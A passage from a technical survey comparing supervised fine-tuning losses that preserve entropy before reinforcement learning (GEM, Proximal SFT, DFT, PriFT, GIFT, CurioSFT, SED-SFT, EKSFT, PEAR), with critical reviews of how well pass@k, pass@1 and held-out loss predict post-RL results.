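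If the training data continue the same context in several ways, with frequencies $p$, training settles where $q = p$, which means that $\pi$ is proportional to $p^\beta$. This is the data's own distribution at a temperature of $1/\beta$. The same solution minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - \gamma H(\pi), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. This version, reverse KL, weights the differences by the model's probabilities instead of the data's. The second term rewards entropy. When the data contains only one continuation, GEM still pushes that continuation's probability toward 1, but much more slowly.

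Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they sampled many answers to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 in code generation. GEM often matched cross-entropy with half as many samples.

### Limiting each update

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow clipping from reinforcement learning. They treat every trace token as part of a successful attempt and maximize

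$$\min\big(r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the model. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token stops gaining once its ratio reaches 1.28, until the software refreshes the copy. The limit mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained for about ten epochs, entropy dropped sharply after each epoch under ordinary SFT but changed smoothly under Proximal SFT. On six mathematics benchmarks, the Proximal SFT version of Qwen began reinforcement learning one point behind the ordinary SFT version and finished 0.9 points ahead, at 53.3%. The Proximal SFT version of Llama began 0.9 points behind and finished 1.2 points ahead, at 41.8%.

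Clipping may not be what preserved the entropy, because entropy was even higher when Zhu and colleagues removed clipping, though training became unstable. This fits the finding from reinforcement learning that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy. Proximal SFT also used a learning rate 20 times lower than ordinary SFT, although it made eight updates per batch instead of one. Cutting the learning rate of ordinary SFT to a quarter raised its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 54.4% to 68.9%, close to Proximal SFT's 73.0%, and lowered its AIME 2024 score by less than a point. The reinforcement learning comparison used ordinary SFT at the higher rate, so some of Proximal SFT's advantage there may come from its lower learning rate.

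The same paper includes a rare result on chat data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on preferred answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and then applied direct preference optimization. On Arena-Hard, a chat test judged by another model, this second step raised the win rate from 17.9% to 26.5% after ordinary SFT and from 11.4% to 36.4% after Proximal SFT. Doubling the length of Proximal SFT raised the win rate before preference optimization to 17.4% but lowered the final win rate to 30.2%. This looks like the pattern in mathematics, but a wider range of attempts can't explain the gain here, because direct preference optimization learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and not from the model's own attempts. Perhaps a less confident model is easier to change.

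### Weighting tokens by their probability

DFT, which Yongliang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies the loss on each trace token by the probability the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg means training treats the weight as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its usual gradient, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. The model therefore learns mostly from the tokens in a trace that already have a high probability.

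In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) argue that these weights reinforce themselves. A likely token gets a large update, which makes it likelier and increases its weight, while unlikely tokens fall further behind. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions with DFT, the probabilities of the trace tokens the model initially favored rose close to one, and those of the least favored fell toward zero.

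PriFT weights each token's loss using a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. PriFT-prob uses the probability that the frozen copy gives the token as the weight. PriFT-mass adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the trace's token, and trains on the position only if the sum is at least 0.5. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. PriFT-mass trains on the position if the trace has the second token, where the sum is 0.70, but skips it if the trace has the third, where the sum is 0.45. The sum for the top token is always 1, so PriFT-mass gives it full weight even at a difficult position like this one, where PriFT-prob would give it a weight of only 0.30.

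DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in which copy of the model supplies the loss weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@16 of 64.1% before fine-tuning. After one epoch on 100,000 mathematics examples, its pass@16 was 53.9% with DFT and 68.6% with PriFT-prob. DFT also left many more tokens with near-zero entropy on held-out solutions.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used two other models and averaged the results over mathematics benchmarks:

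| Model | Loss | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary SFT | 17.8% | 50.3% | 32.2% | 61.6% |
| | DFT | 31.4% | 54.2% | 35.2% | 59.1% |
| | PriFT-prob | 31.4% | 63.7% | 38.6% | 66.0% |
| | PriFT-mass | 32.7% | 64.5% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 55.0% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| | DFT | 36.4% | 57.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
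| | PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 63.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| | PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 65.6% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT produced a much stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT, but that checkpoint improved far less during reinforcement learning. With the larger model, DFT started 13 points ahead on pass@1 and finished 3 points behind. With the smaller model, it stayed ahead on pass@1 but lost its lead on pass@16. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues attribute this to DFT concentrating probability on a few ways of reasoning.

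Part of the large gain from reinforcement learning after ordinary SFT was probably a recovery, because SFT had lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 29.9% by almost seven points. The results for this model are also evidence against using pass@16 before reinforcement learning to predict the finished model's range. PriFT-mass was more than ten points ahead of ordinary SFT on pass@16 before reinforcement learning, but nearly three points behind afterwards.

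### The objection to a plain entropy bonus

A more obvious way to keep entropy high is to subtract $\alpha H$ from the SFT loss, so that training rewards uncertainty directly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, argue that this raises entropy without useful exploration. Their argument starts from an identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U) = \log|V| - H(\pi)$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$. Raising entropy is therefore the same as moving the model toward giving every token equal probability, including tokens that make no sense. In reinforcement learning, the reward eventually shows whether an unusual token led to a correct answer, but SFT has no such check. An entropy bonus at every position also raises entropy on names and numbers, where usually only one choice is right.

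Experiments with an entropy bonus used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 mathematics problems. A small weight on the bonus hardly changed entropy, while a weight of 0.08 or more made entropy explode and training unstable. A weight of 0.06 raised entropy without reliably improving pass@32 on AIME 2024, and it lowered the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge from 51.3% to 50.4%. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised that average to 52.3%.

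These differences are small, and all were measured before reinforcement learning. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to models trained with a plain entropy bonus and reports moderate improvements over ordinary SFT. The objection that the bonus is hard to tune is therefore better supported than the objection that it never helps.

*GIFT* proposes a different target for SFT. It starts from the base model's probabilities and adds a constant to the logit of the trace's token:

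$$\pi^*(v) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbf{1}[v=y]}$$

If the base model gives the trace's token a probability of 0.1 and $\beta$ is 3, the target is 0.69. The other tokens share the remaining 0.31 in their original proportions. Ordinary SFT is the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Unlike GEM, this loss has a definite stopping point even when the data contain only one continuation.

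After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% across four mathematics and two code benchmarks with *GIFT* and 55.1% with ordinary SFT. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.1% with *GIFT* and 34.1% with ordinary SFT. Label smoothing, which spreads the freed probability regardless of plausibility, lowered the results, as it did in Aphale and Liu's code experiments. These results support the objection's point about where the extra probability goes.

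### Self-distillation at a raised temperature

Wang, Gu and colleagues built CurioSFT to add uncertainty only among tokens that are already plausible under the model. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model with its temperature raised, which keeps the tokens in the same order of probability. They prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence of all those with the required entropy.

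At each position, the method measures the teacher's entropy $H_t$ and decides how much to add:

$$\Delta_t = 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(2\,(H_t - 1.2)\big)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A position with an entropy of 0.1 nats has a target only 0.05 nats higher, while one at 2 nats has a target 0.42 nats higher. The software then searches between 1.1 and 1.5 for the temperature that comes closest to the target. Finally, it adds a term to the SFT loss that penalizes differences between the model and this teacher:

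$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}\right)^2$$

The extra steps made training about 25% slower. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy and the first accuracy column describe the model before reinforcement learning:

| Loss | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
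|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0.15 | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| With entropy bonus | 0.36 | 48.1% | not given |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

The table as a whole gives little support to entropy as the explanation for CurioSFT's final score, which was five points higher than ordinary SFT's. CurioSFT did have more entropy than ordinary SFT, but GEM had twice the entropy of Proximal SFT and finished slightly lower. The five SFT losses with final scores ranked in the same order by accuracy before reinforcement learning as by final score, except that DFT and ordinary SFT, which had started 0.1 points apart, swapped places.

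The base model had half the entropy of the ordinary SFT model. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe a rapid collapse of entropy during SFT, so entropy presumably rose first, as it did in the experiment by Fu, Chen and colleagues. The traces may have raised entropy by teaching the model a longer and less certain style of reasoning.

On other models, CurioSFT's final lead over ordinary SFT was smaller. It was 2.3 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

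### Treating uncertain positions separately

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a penalty at positions where the model has real alternatives. They sum the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position and apply the penalty only where this sum is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that it exempts 70% of tokens. At the remaining positions the loss is

$$-\log p + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

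where $p$ is the probability of the trace's token. They describe the penalty as pushing $p$ toward 0.5. But the slope of the combined loss is $(2p+1)(p-1)/p$, which is negative for every $p$ below 1, so training still raises the probability all the way. The penalty only slows the last part. At $p = 0.9$, the push is 28% as strong as under ordinary SFT.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SED-SFT produced more varied wording than cross-entropy, with a self-BLEU of 35.6 compared with 43.1 (lower means more varied). After reinforcement learning, it averaged 37.7% over eight mathematics benchmarks, two points more than cross-entropy. More varied wording did not always lead to higher accuracy, since GEM had the second most varied responses, with a self-BLEU of 38.5, but averaged three points less than cross-entropy.

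The two-point gain is also sensitive to the share of tokens exempted. Exempting 50% or 80% of tokens instead of 70% reduced the gain to less than 0.1 points, and exempting 20% left SED-SFT 1.5 points behind cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues seem to have compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main result, which would inflate the gain reported for the best setting.

EKSFT goes further and stops imitating the trace at some positions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, select the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy, and the 20% where the model has moved farthest from its original distribution. The two sets overlap, so together they cover about 27% of tokens. Call this combined set $M$. The loss is

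$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{t \notin M}\log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \frac{0.05}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

where $\overline{M}$ contains all other tokens and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. At the selected positions, the trace's token has no influence. The loss there rewards entropy and penalizes movement away from the original model.

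They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on only 3,000 traces, then ran reinforcement learning on 43,000 other problems. The scores are averages over four sets of competition problems:

| Model | Loss | pass@1 before RL | pass@32 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@32 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No SFT | 29.7% | 55.8% | 43.4% | 66.2% |
| | Ordinary SFT | 41.0% | 63.3% | 45.8% | 70.2% |
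| | DFT | 35.5% | 59.7% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| | Proximal SFT | 38.6% | 57.4% | 45.9% | 68.4% |
| | EKSFT | 41.7% | 68.4% | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | No SFT | 31.2% | 60.6% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| | Ordinary SFT | 39.1% | 70.4% | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| | DFT | 36.2% | 62.4% | 39.9% | 65.9% |
| | Proximal SFT | 31.1% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 69.6% |
| | EKSFT | 43.1% | 71.8% | 51.1% | 78.3% |

EKSFT finished 5.6 points ahead of ordinary SFT on pass@32 at both sizes, a difference of about eight problems each time. Ordinary SFT raised final pass@1 by only about two points compared with skipping SFT, and DFT did worse than no SFT.

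With the smaller model, neither half of EKSFT alone beat ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT averaged 41.0% on pass@1, compared with 39.4% for masking without the extra terms and 39.2% for the extra terms without masking. An entropy bonus may therefore help little at a position where the loss still trains the model to predict the trace's token.

A control experiment raises some doubt about how stable these scores are. When Liu, Sun and colleagues masked a random 10% of tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 35.0%, from 46.3% with ordinary SFT. They take this as evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but masking 10% of tokens would not normally lower accuracy that much, and EKSFT masks more than twice as many.

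### Weighting tokens by what comes next

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, addresses the concern that SFT trains a model on passages it will rarely generate later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose PEAR, which reduces the weight of tokens that lead into such passages. It uses importance weights, a standard way to estimate how one policy would behave from data that another policy generated.

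For each trace token, PEAR divides the student's probability by the teacher's:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}$$

The simplest version multiplies these ratios over the whole trace and gives every token the same weight. The token-level version uses only the ratios that come after the token:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$$

where $T$ is the length of the trace and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The loss on token $t$ is then $-G_t \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$, and training treats $G_t$ as fixed.

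Suppose a trace consists of steps A, B and C. After A, the teacher takes B with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8, while the student would take them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the weight on A is $(0.1 \times 0.2)/(0.9 \times 0.8) = 0.028$, so the student hardly learns to take A. Learning A would be of little use if the student then failed to take B and C.

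DFT weights each token by its own probability, while PEAR's token-level version bases the weight on the continuation. A rare step therefore keeps its weight under PEAR if the student is likely to produce the rest of the solution. This matters because reinforcement learning might otherwise take too long to find that step.

A product of many ratios can easily become very large or very small. If each ratio in a 1,000-token trace were 0.95, the product would be about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. PEAR therefore limits both the individual ratios and the final weights. A third version gives all tokens in a block the same weight, which smooths the weights further. PEAR can also include failed attempts in the data, with a loss term that makes the model less likely to produce them.

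PEAR needs the teacher's probability for every token in a trace, which a company that sells access to the teacher may not disclose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested PEAR with substitute models and report that it remained effective.

### Nineteen checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning

Before presenting PEAR, Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked whether a loss that gives a better SFT model also gives a better model after reinforcement learning. They compared 19 checkpoints on synthetic logic puzzles from SynLogic, a generator with automatic checkers, and removed training examples that overlapped with the test set. The losses included ordinary SFT, SFT with four strengths of KL penalty, and several that give more weight to either likely or unlikely tokens. They then trained every checkpoint with the same reinforcement learning procedure.

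The rankings changed substantially after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TopLogP, which trains only on tokens whose probability is above a threshold, had the best checkpoint before reinforcement learning and the worst after it, below ordinary SFT. DFT also favors likely tokens, and in *PriFT* it started well but gained little, so the weakness appears in both puzzles and mathematics.

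When the losses were ranked before reinforcement learning by pass@k at large k or by majority-vote accuracy, the rankings also did not always match the final ones. Pass@k is therefore not a dependable way to choose between losses. But the mismatches don't show that it is unrelated to the final ranking, so a team might still do better with it than by choosing at random.

PEAR gave the best starting model in this comparison. The tests covered puzzles and mathematics, using six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a pass@1 on SynLogic of 38.3% with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary SFT, the largest gain on that benchmark. The largest gain on AIME 2025 was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had a pass@8 of 35% with PEAR and 5% with ordinary SFT.

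Those are the best cases, and ordinary SFT did very badly in both. The AIME gain corresponds to nine problems. The weights of the PEAR-trained model also changed less during reinforcement learning. This may be because SFT had left less to undo, but a model's weights can change less for other reasons.

If the teacher and the student both assign a passage low probability, PEAR's ratio can still be close to 1. This is another reason PEAR need not conflict with the good results Mu and colleagues got from moderately unlikely traces.

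### Rival losses on the same benchmarks

Several of these papers test one another's methods. The table shows how far each loss finished above or below ordinary SFT after reinforcement learning, in points of average accuracy. A dash means that the paper gives no usable figure. The last column is the method that the paper introduced:

| Study | Model | DFT | GEM | Proximal SFT | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
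| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | – | +0.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | – | +1.2 |
| Wang, Salzmann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +3.0 | – | – | +6.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | −3.0 | – | – | +5.0 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.7 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | +1.4 | +5.0 |
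| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | −0.6 | −0.5 | – | +1.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −4.7 | −3.0 | – | +2.1 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | – | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | −8.4 | – | −0.5 | +2.8 |

In every row that compares methods, the paper's own method scores best. Researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method, and a method that failed would probably not have become a paper. Results from teams testing someone else's method are therefore more informative. In such tests, Proximal SFT scored between 0.5 points below and 3.1 points above ordinary SFT, and GEM helped in one setup and hurt in two.

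Most of the models are versions of Qwen, and nearly all of the benchmarks test mathematics. The PriFT paper also reports gains in coding, and the EKSFT paper in tool use, but only before reinforcement learning. The papers on CurioSFT, EKSFT and Proximal SFT don't report repeated runs for their reinforcement learning results, so a difference of one or two points could be noise. *PriFT* does report several random seeds for its SFT results.

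DFT's results vary too much for noise to be the whole explanation, and some of the variation may come from the traces. DFT protects what a model already does, so it would make sense for it to work best when the traces have little to teach the model. In the *PriFT* experiments, ordinary SFT made Qwen3-8B-Base worse, so DFT had an advantage because it mostly ignores unfamiliar tokens. In the EKSFT experiments, SFT raised Qwen3-4B from 29.7% to 41.0%, and DFT produced only about half of that gain. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning traces, and DFT left it at 10.7% on AIME 2024, slightly below its original 11.3%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 22.1%. The CurioSFT experiments don't fit this account, since the model learned as much from DeepSeek-R1's traces with DFT as with ordinary SFT.

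## Which measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict its result

Measuring a checkpoint takes far less computation than training it with reinforcement learning, so developers would like to choose a starting model from measurements alone. In the largest study of this problem, pass@64 after SFT predicted the models' ranking after reinforcement learning better than pass@1 did. Later experiments only partly support pass@k as a predictor, and each of the usual measurements has failed to predict the result in at least one case.

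### A million GPU hours of SFT and GRPO

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (ICLR 2026), Kang and colleagues tested the common assumption that the best SFT model is also the best starting model for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics traces from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, then trained it with GRPO on MATH problems. They fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on traces from AceReasoner1.1-SFT, then trained them on problems from DeepScaleR. The project took more than a million GPU hours.

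Each GRPO run went through its problems three times, with 16 rollouts per problem, and lasted up to five days on eight GPUs. For each SFT recipe, Kang and colleagues repeated the run at least four times, tested at least four checkpoints and kept the best score. The score was pass@1 averaged over seven benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME 1983–2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and Minerva. They sampled 64 attempts per problem to measure pass@1 and 256 to measure pass@64.

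The experiments varied SFT in two ways. In one set, all traces came from the same source, and only the number of examples and epochs changed. In the other, every model trained for one epoch, but on a different selection of traces: the shortest, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

### More epochs and shorter traces

Mistral's SFT score kept rising through four epochs on the same traces, but training for more than two epochs did not improve its score after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues also report that eight epochs of SFT gave a better SFT score than two, but a worse score after reinforcement learning.

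With the same amount of SFT computation, two epochs on half of the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. But in one comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on more varied, unrepeated traces started reinforcement learning 5 points behind models trained on repeated traces and finished 5.9 points ahead. Some of those recipes also differed in learning rate, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

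Training on short traces had a similar effect to training for extra epochs. Llama's SFT score rose faster with the shortest traces than with random ones, but its final score was clearly lower. Kang and colleagues think the model learns short traces easily because they resemble what it already writes, and that it learns less about hard reasoning from them. One of their samples takes about 700 tokens to work out how long a train needs to cross a bridge, while the longest traces run to about 8,000 tokens. Selecting short traces therefore also selects easy questions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of trace length from that of question difficulty.

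Fine-tuning Mistral on a small number of short traces lowered both its score after SFT and its final score after reinforcement learning below those of the model without SFT. As the number of traces grew, the SFT score recovered before the final score did, so a team that looked only at the SFT score would have concluded too soon that the model had recovered.

Qwen3-4B responded differently. SFT raised its score substantially, but adding more examples left the score after reinforcement learning about the same, and repeating them for more epochs lowered that score. Training on the longest traces improved the final score, and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short traces gave the best Qwen3 result in the study. The other selections of traces made the final score worse than reinforcement learning without SFT.

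### Loss on held-out traces

Kang and colleagues propose two predictors to replace the SFT score. One is the average loss on traces held out from the SFT dataset. As they trained for more epochs on the same traces, accuracy kept improving, but the held-out loss eventually rose steeply. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

Loss and accuracy can rise together because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives the trace's token a probability of 0.9 at nine positions out of ten and 0.1 at the tenth. If further training moves these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.001, the model still ranks the same tokens first, but its average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.70. Entropy would fall in this example because the model has become more certain, but only the rise in loss shows that some of that certainty is misplaced.

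This predictor works only when all the models learned from the same kind of trace. The expected loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the traces, which sets the lowest loss any model can reach. Suppose one dataset has routine traces with an unpredictability of 0.30 nats per token, and a model trained on it has a loss 0.10 above that minimum. Another dataset has more varied traces, at 0.60 nats, and its model is only 0.05 above the minimum. The second model has learned its data better, but its loss is 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the first. A fair comparison would need a shared set of held-out traces that represents both datasets, which Kang and colleagues did not have.

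### Pass@1 against pass@64

The other predictor is pass@64. In these runs, GRPO sampled each training problem 48 times in total, so pass@64 on similar problems roughly estimates how many training problems the model would have solved at least once even without improving during training.

Kang and colleagues tested the predictors in two ways. They computed the rank correlation between each measurement and the final score. They also fitted a straight line to a random selection of SFT models, used it to predict the final scores of the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The resulting R² is the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions account for. The table gives R² for lines fitted to about half of the models:

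| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT models | Rank correlation, pass@1 | Rank correlation, pass@64 | R², pass@1 | R², pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Dataset | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was ahead in every row. Pass@1 was still informative, since a correlation of 0.7 is far better than guessing.

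Held-out loss, which applies only to the first two rows, had rank correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral. It predicted Mistral's actual scores with an R² of 0.79, better than pass@64 did. It also takes much less compute, because the model reads existing traces instead of generating attempts.

Kang and colleagues suggest discarding checkpoints that have both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by pass@64. A team that wants to predict the final score, not just the ranking, first needs to run reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints to fit the line.

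### How far to trust the correlations

The project trained hundreds of models, but each correlation is calculated from only 10 to 17 SFT models. With 16 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for a rank correlation of 0.75, and about 0.85 to 0.98 for a rank correlation of 0.95.

The correlations in the dataset experiments are averages over three groups of models with similar SFT budgets, so a typical group had only four to six models. Swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.80 in a group of four and to 0.50 in a group of three. Pass@64 predicted the result better than pass@1 in all six groups, three for each starting model, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one correlation.

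Kang and colleagues also measured the predictors and the final scores on the same seven benchmarks. A checkpoint that happened to suit those benchmarks would score well both times, so the predictors probably correlate less strongly with performance on new problems. But pass@1 was measured on those benchmarks too, so the overlap does not easily explain why pass@64 predicted the final scores better.

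Keeping only the best score is more questionable. With four runs and four checkpoints per run, each SFT model had at least 16 scores. If these were independent and had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 would be about 1.8 points above the average. With a standard deviation of two points, it would be about 3.5 points above. Keeping the best score therefore favors starting models whose results vary more, and it hides failed runs. A developer who can do only one run would care more about the average.

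Kang and colleagues left Qwen3-4B out of the quantitative tests because its final scores were close together whatever SFT it had received. This is reasonable, since no predictor can rank models that score the same. But the correlations therefore describe only cases where SFT affects the final score, and a team can't know in advance whether its own model is one of them. The exclusion also seems slightly inconsistent with their description of some Qwen3 selections as significantly worse than others.

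Another problem is that the final score includes the starting score. If three models start at 20%, 30% and 40% and each gains ten points, accuracy before reinforcement learning perfectly predicts accuracy afterwards, even though it is unrelated to how much each model improves.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, measured how much this matters for individual problems. Duan tested 18 post-training runs of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on problems the original models rarely solved. To find out how much any predictor could hope to explain, Duan split the runs of each model into halves and checked how well the halves agreed on which problems improved. If two halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the average over all runs is

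$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and a signal with correlation $\rho$ captures $\rho^2/R$ of the explainable variance. With $r = 0.67$, for example, $R$ is 0.80, so a signal with a correlation of 0.5 captures 31%.

In Duan's two models, measurements taken before reinforcement learning accounted for 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in gains. The original model's success rate on a problem correlated only weakly with the gain (0.19 and 0.29). Duan compared problems within one model rather than different checkpoints, so these percentages do not carry over to Kang and colleagues' experiments, but the distinction between predicting final accuracy and predicting gains still applies. In their data, pass@64 adds some predictive information to pass@1, but they did not report how well it predicts the gain.

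### Later tests of pass@k

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, got clearer results from a simpler task. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations. Qu varied how many examples combining the operations each model saw in SFT, then gave the 18 resulting checkpoints the same GRPO training.

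Nine checkpoints had a pass@64 of zero on the 150 test problems, and eight of them learned nothing. The other nine checkpoints all improved. Among them, Qu's scores give a rank correlation with final pass@1 of 0.98 for pass@64 and 0.97 for pass@1 before reinforcement learning. The result on this task depended mainly on whether the model ever succeeded, which can be seen from either measurement.

The exception was a Gemma-3-1B checkpoint whose pass@1 rose from zero to 47.6%. Qu found in its logs that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start. Measuring pass@k on the training prompts, not just on the test problems, would have revealed them.

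Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that pass@k before and after reinforcement learning generally rose together across pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that pass@k can help choose between SFT checkpoints, because almost any measure of ability improves with pretraining. With some early checkpoints, reinforcement learning worked with one random seed and failed with another, a difference that could not be predicted from any measurement of the starting checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked.

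Aphale and Liu's code experiments provide the clearest evidence against using pass@k to predict the result of reinforcement learning. Across their five Qwen checkpoints, pass@64 before reinforcement learning stayed between 89.7% and 93.2%, while peak pass@10 during training ranged from 48.1% to 80.6%. Pass@64 was too close to its maximum to distinguish the checkpoints well. A smaller k did not help for Qwen. In their evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 before and after reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of −0.70. For DeepSeek, the two rankings matched exactly, though the final scores were within 4.3 points of each other.

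Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that the correlation between pass@k before and after GRPO was close to zero for every k from 1 to 32. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K traces in 361 ways, inserting six kinds of error into between 10% and 100% of the traces. Average pass@2 after SFT fell from 43.6% with clean traces to 13.8% when every trace contained an error. After GRPO, even the worst version finished within two points of the model trained on clean traces, at about 60%.

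The final scores varied so little that there was almost nothing to predict, as with Qwen3-4B. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, but it shows that a large difference in pass@k can be irrelevant to the final score. SFT still mattered, since GRPO without it reached only 35.0%. Most surprisingly, GRPO reached 69.3% after SFT on just eight three-line traces with wrong sums, which could teach the format but no correct arithmetic. Eight similar traces with correct sums led to only 60.9%, which suggests that results from such tiny sets are partly luck.

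### Problems that the usual measurements miss

Pass@1 does not always predict whether reinforcement learning will remain stable. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run code while solving mathematics problems. They started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Only the run from the 8-epoch checkpoint remained stable, although the 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1.

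They traced the later checkpoint's problem to a mismatch between the program that generates the rollouts and the one that recomputes token probabilities for the update. Small numerical differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities, especially for very unlikely tokens. The gap was about five times as large at 16 epochs as at 8. Success rates and entropy do not measure it directly, but a team can check it before reinforcement learning by running both programs on the same rollouts.

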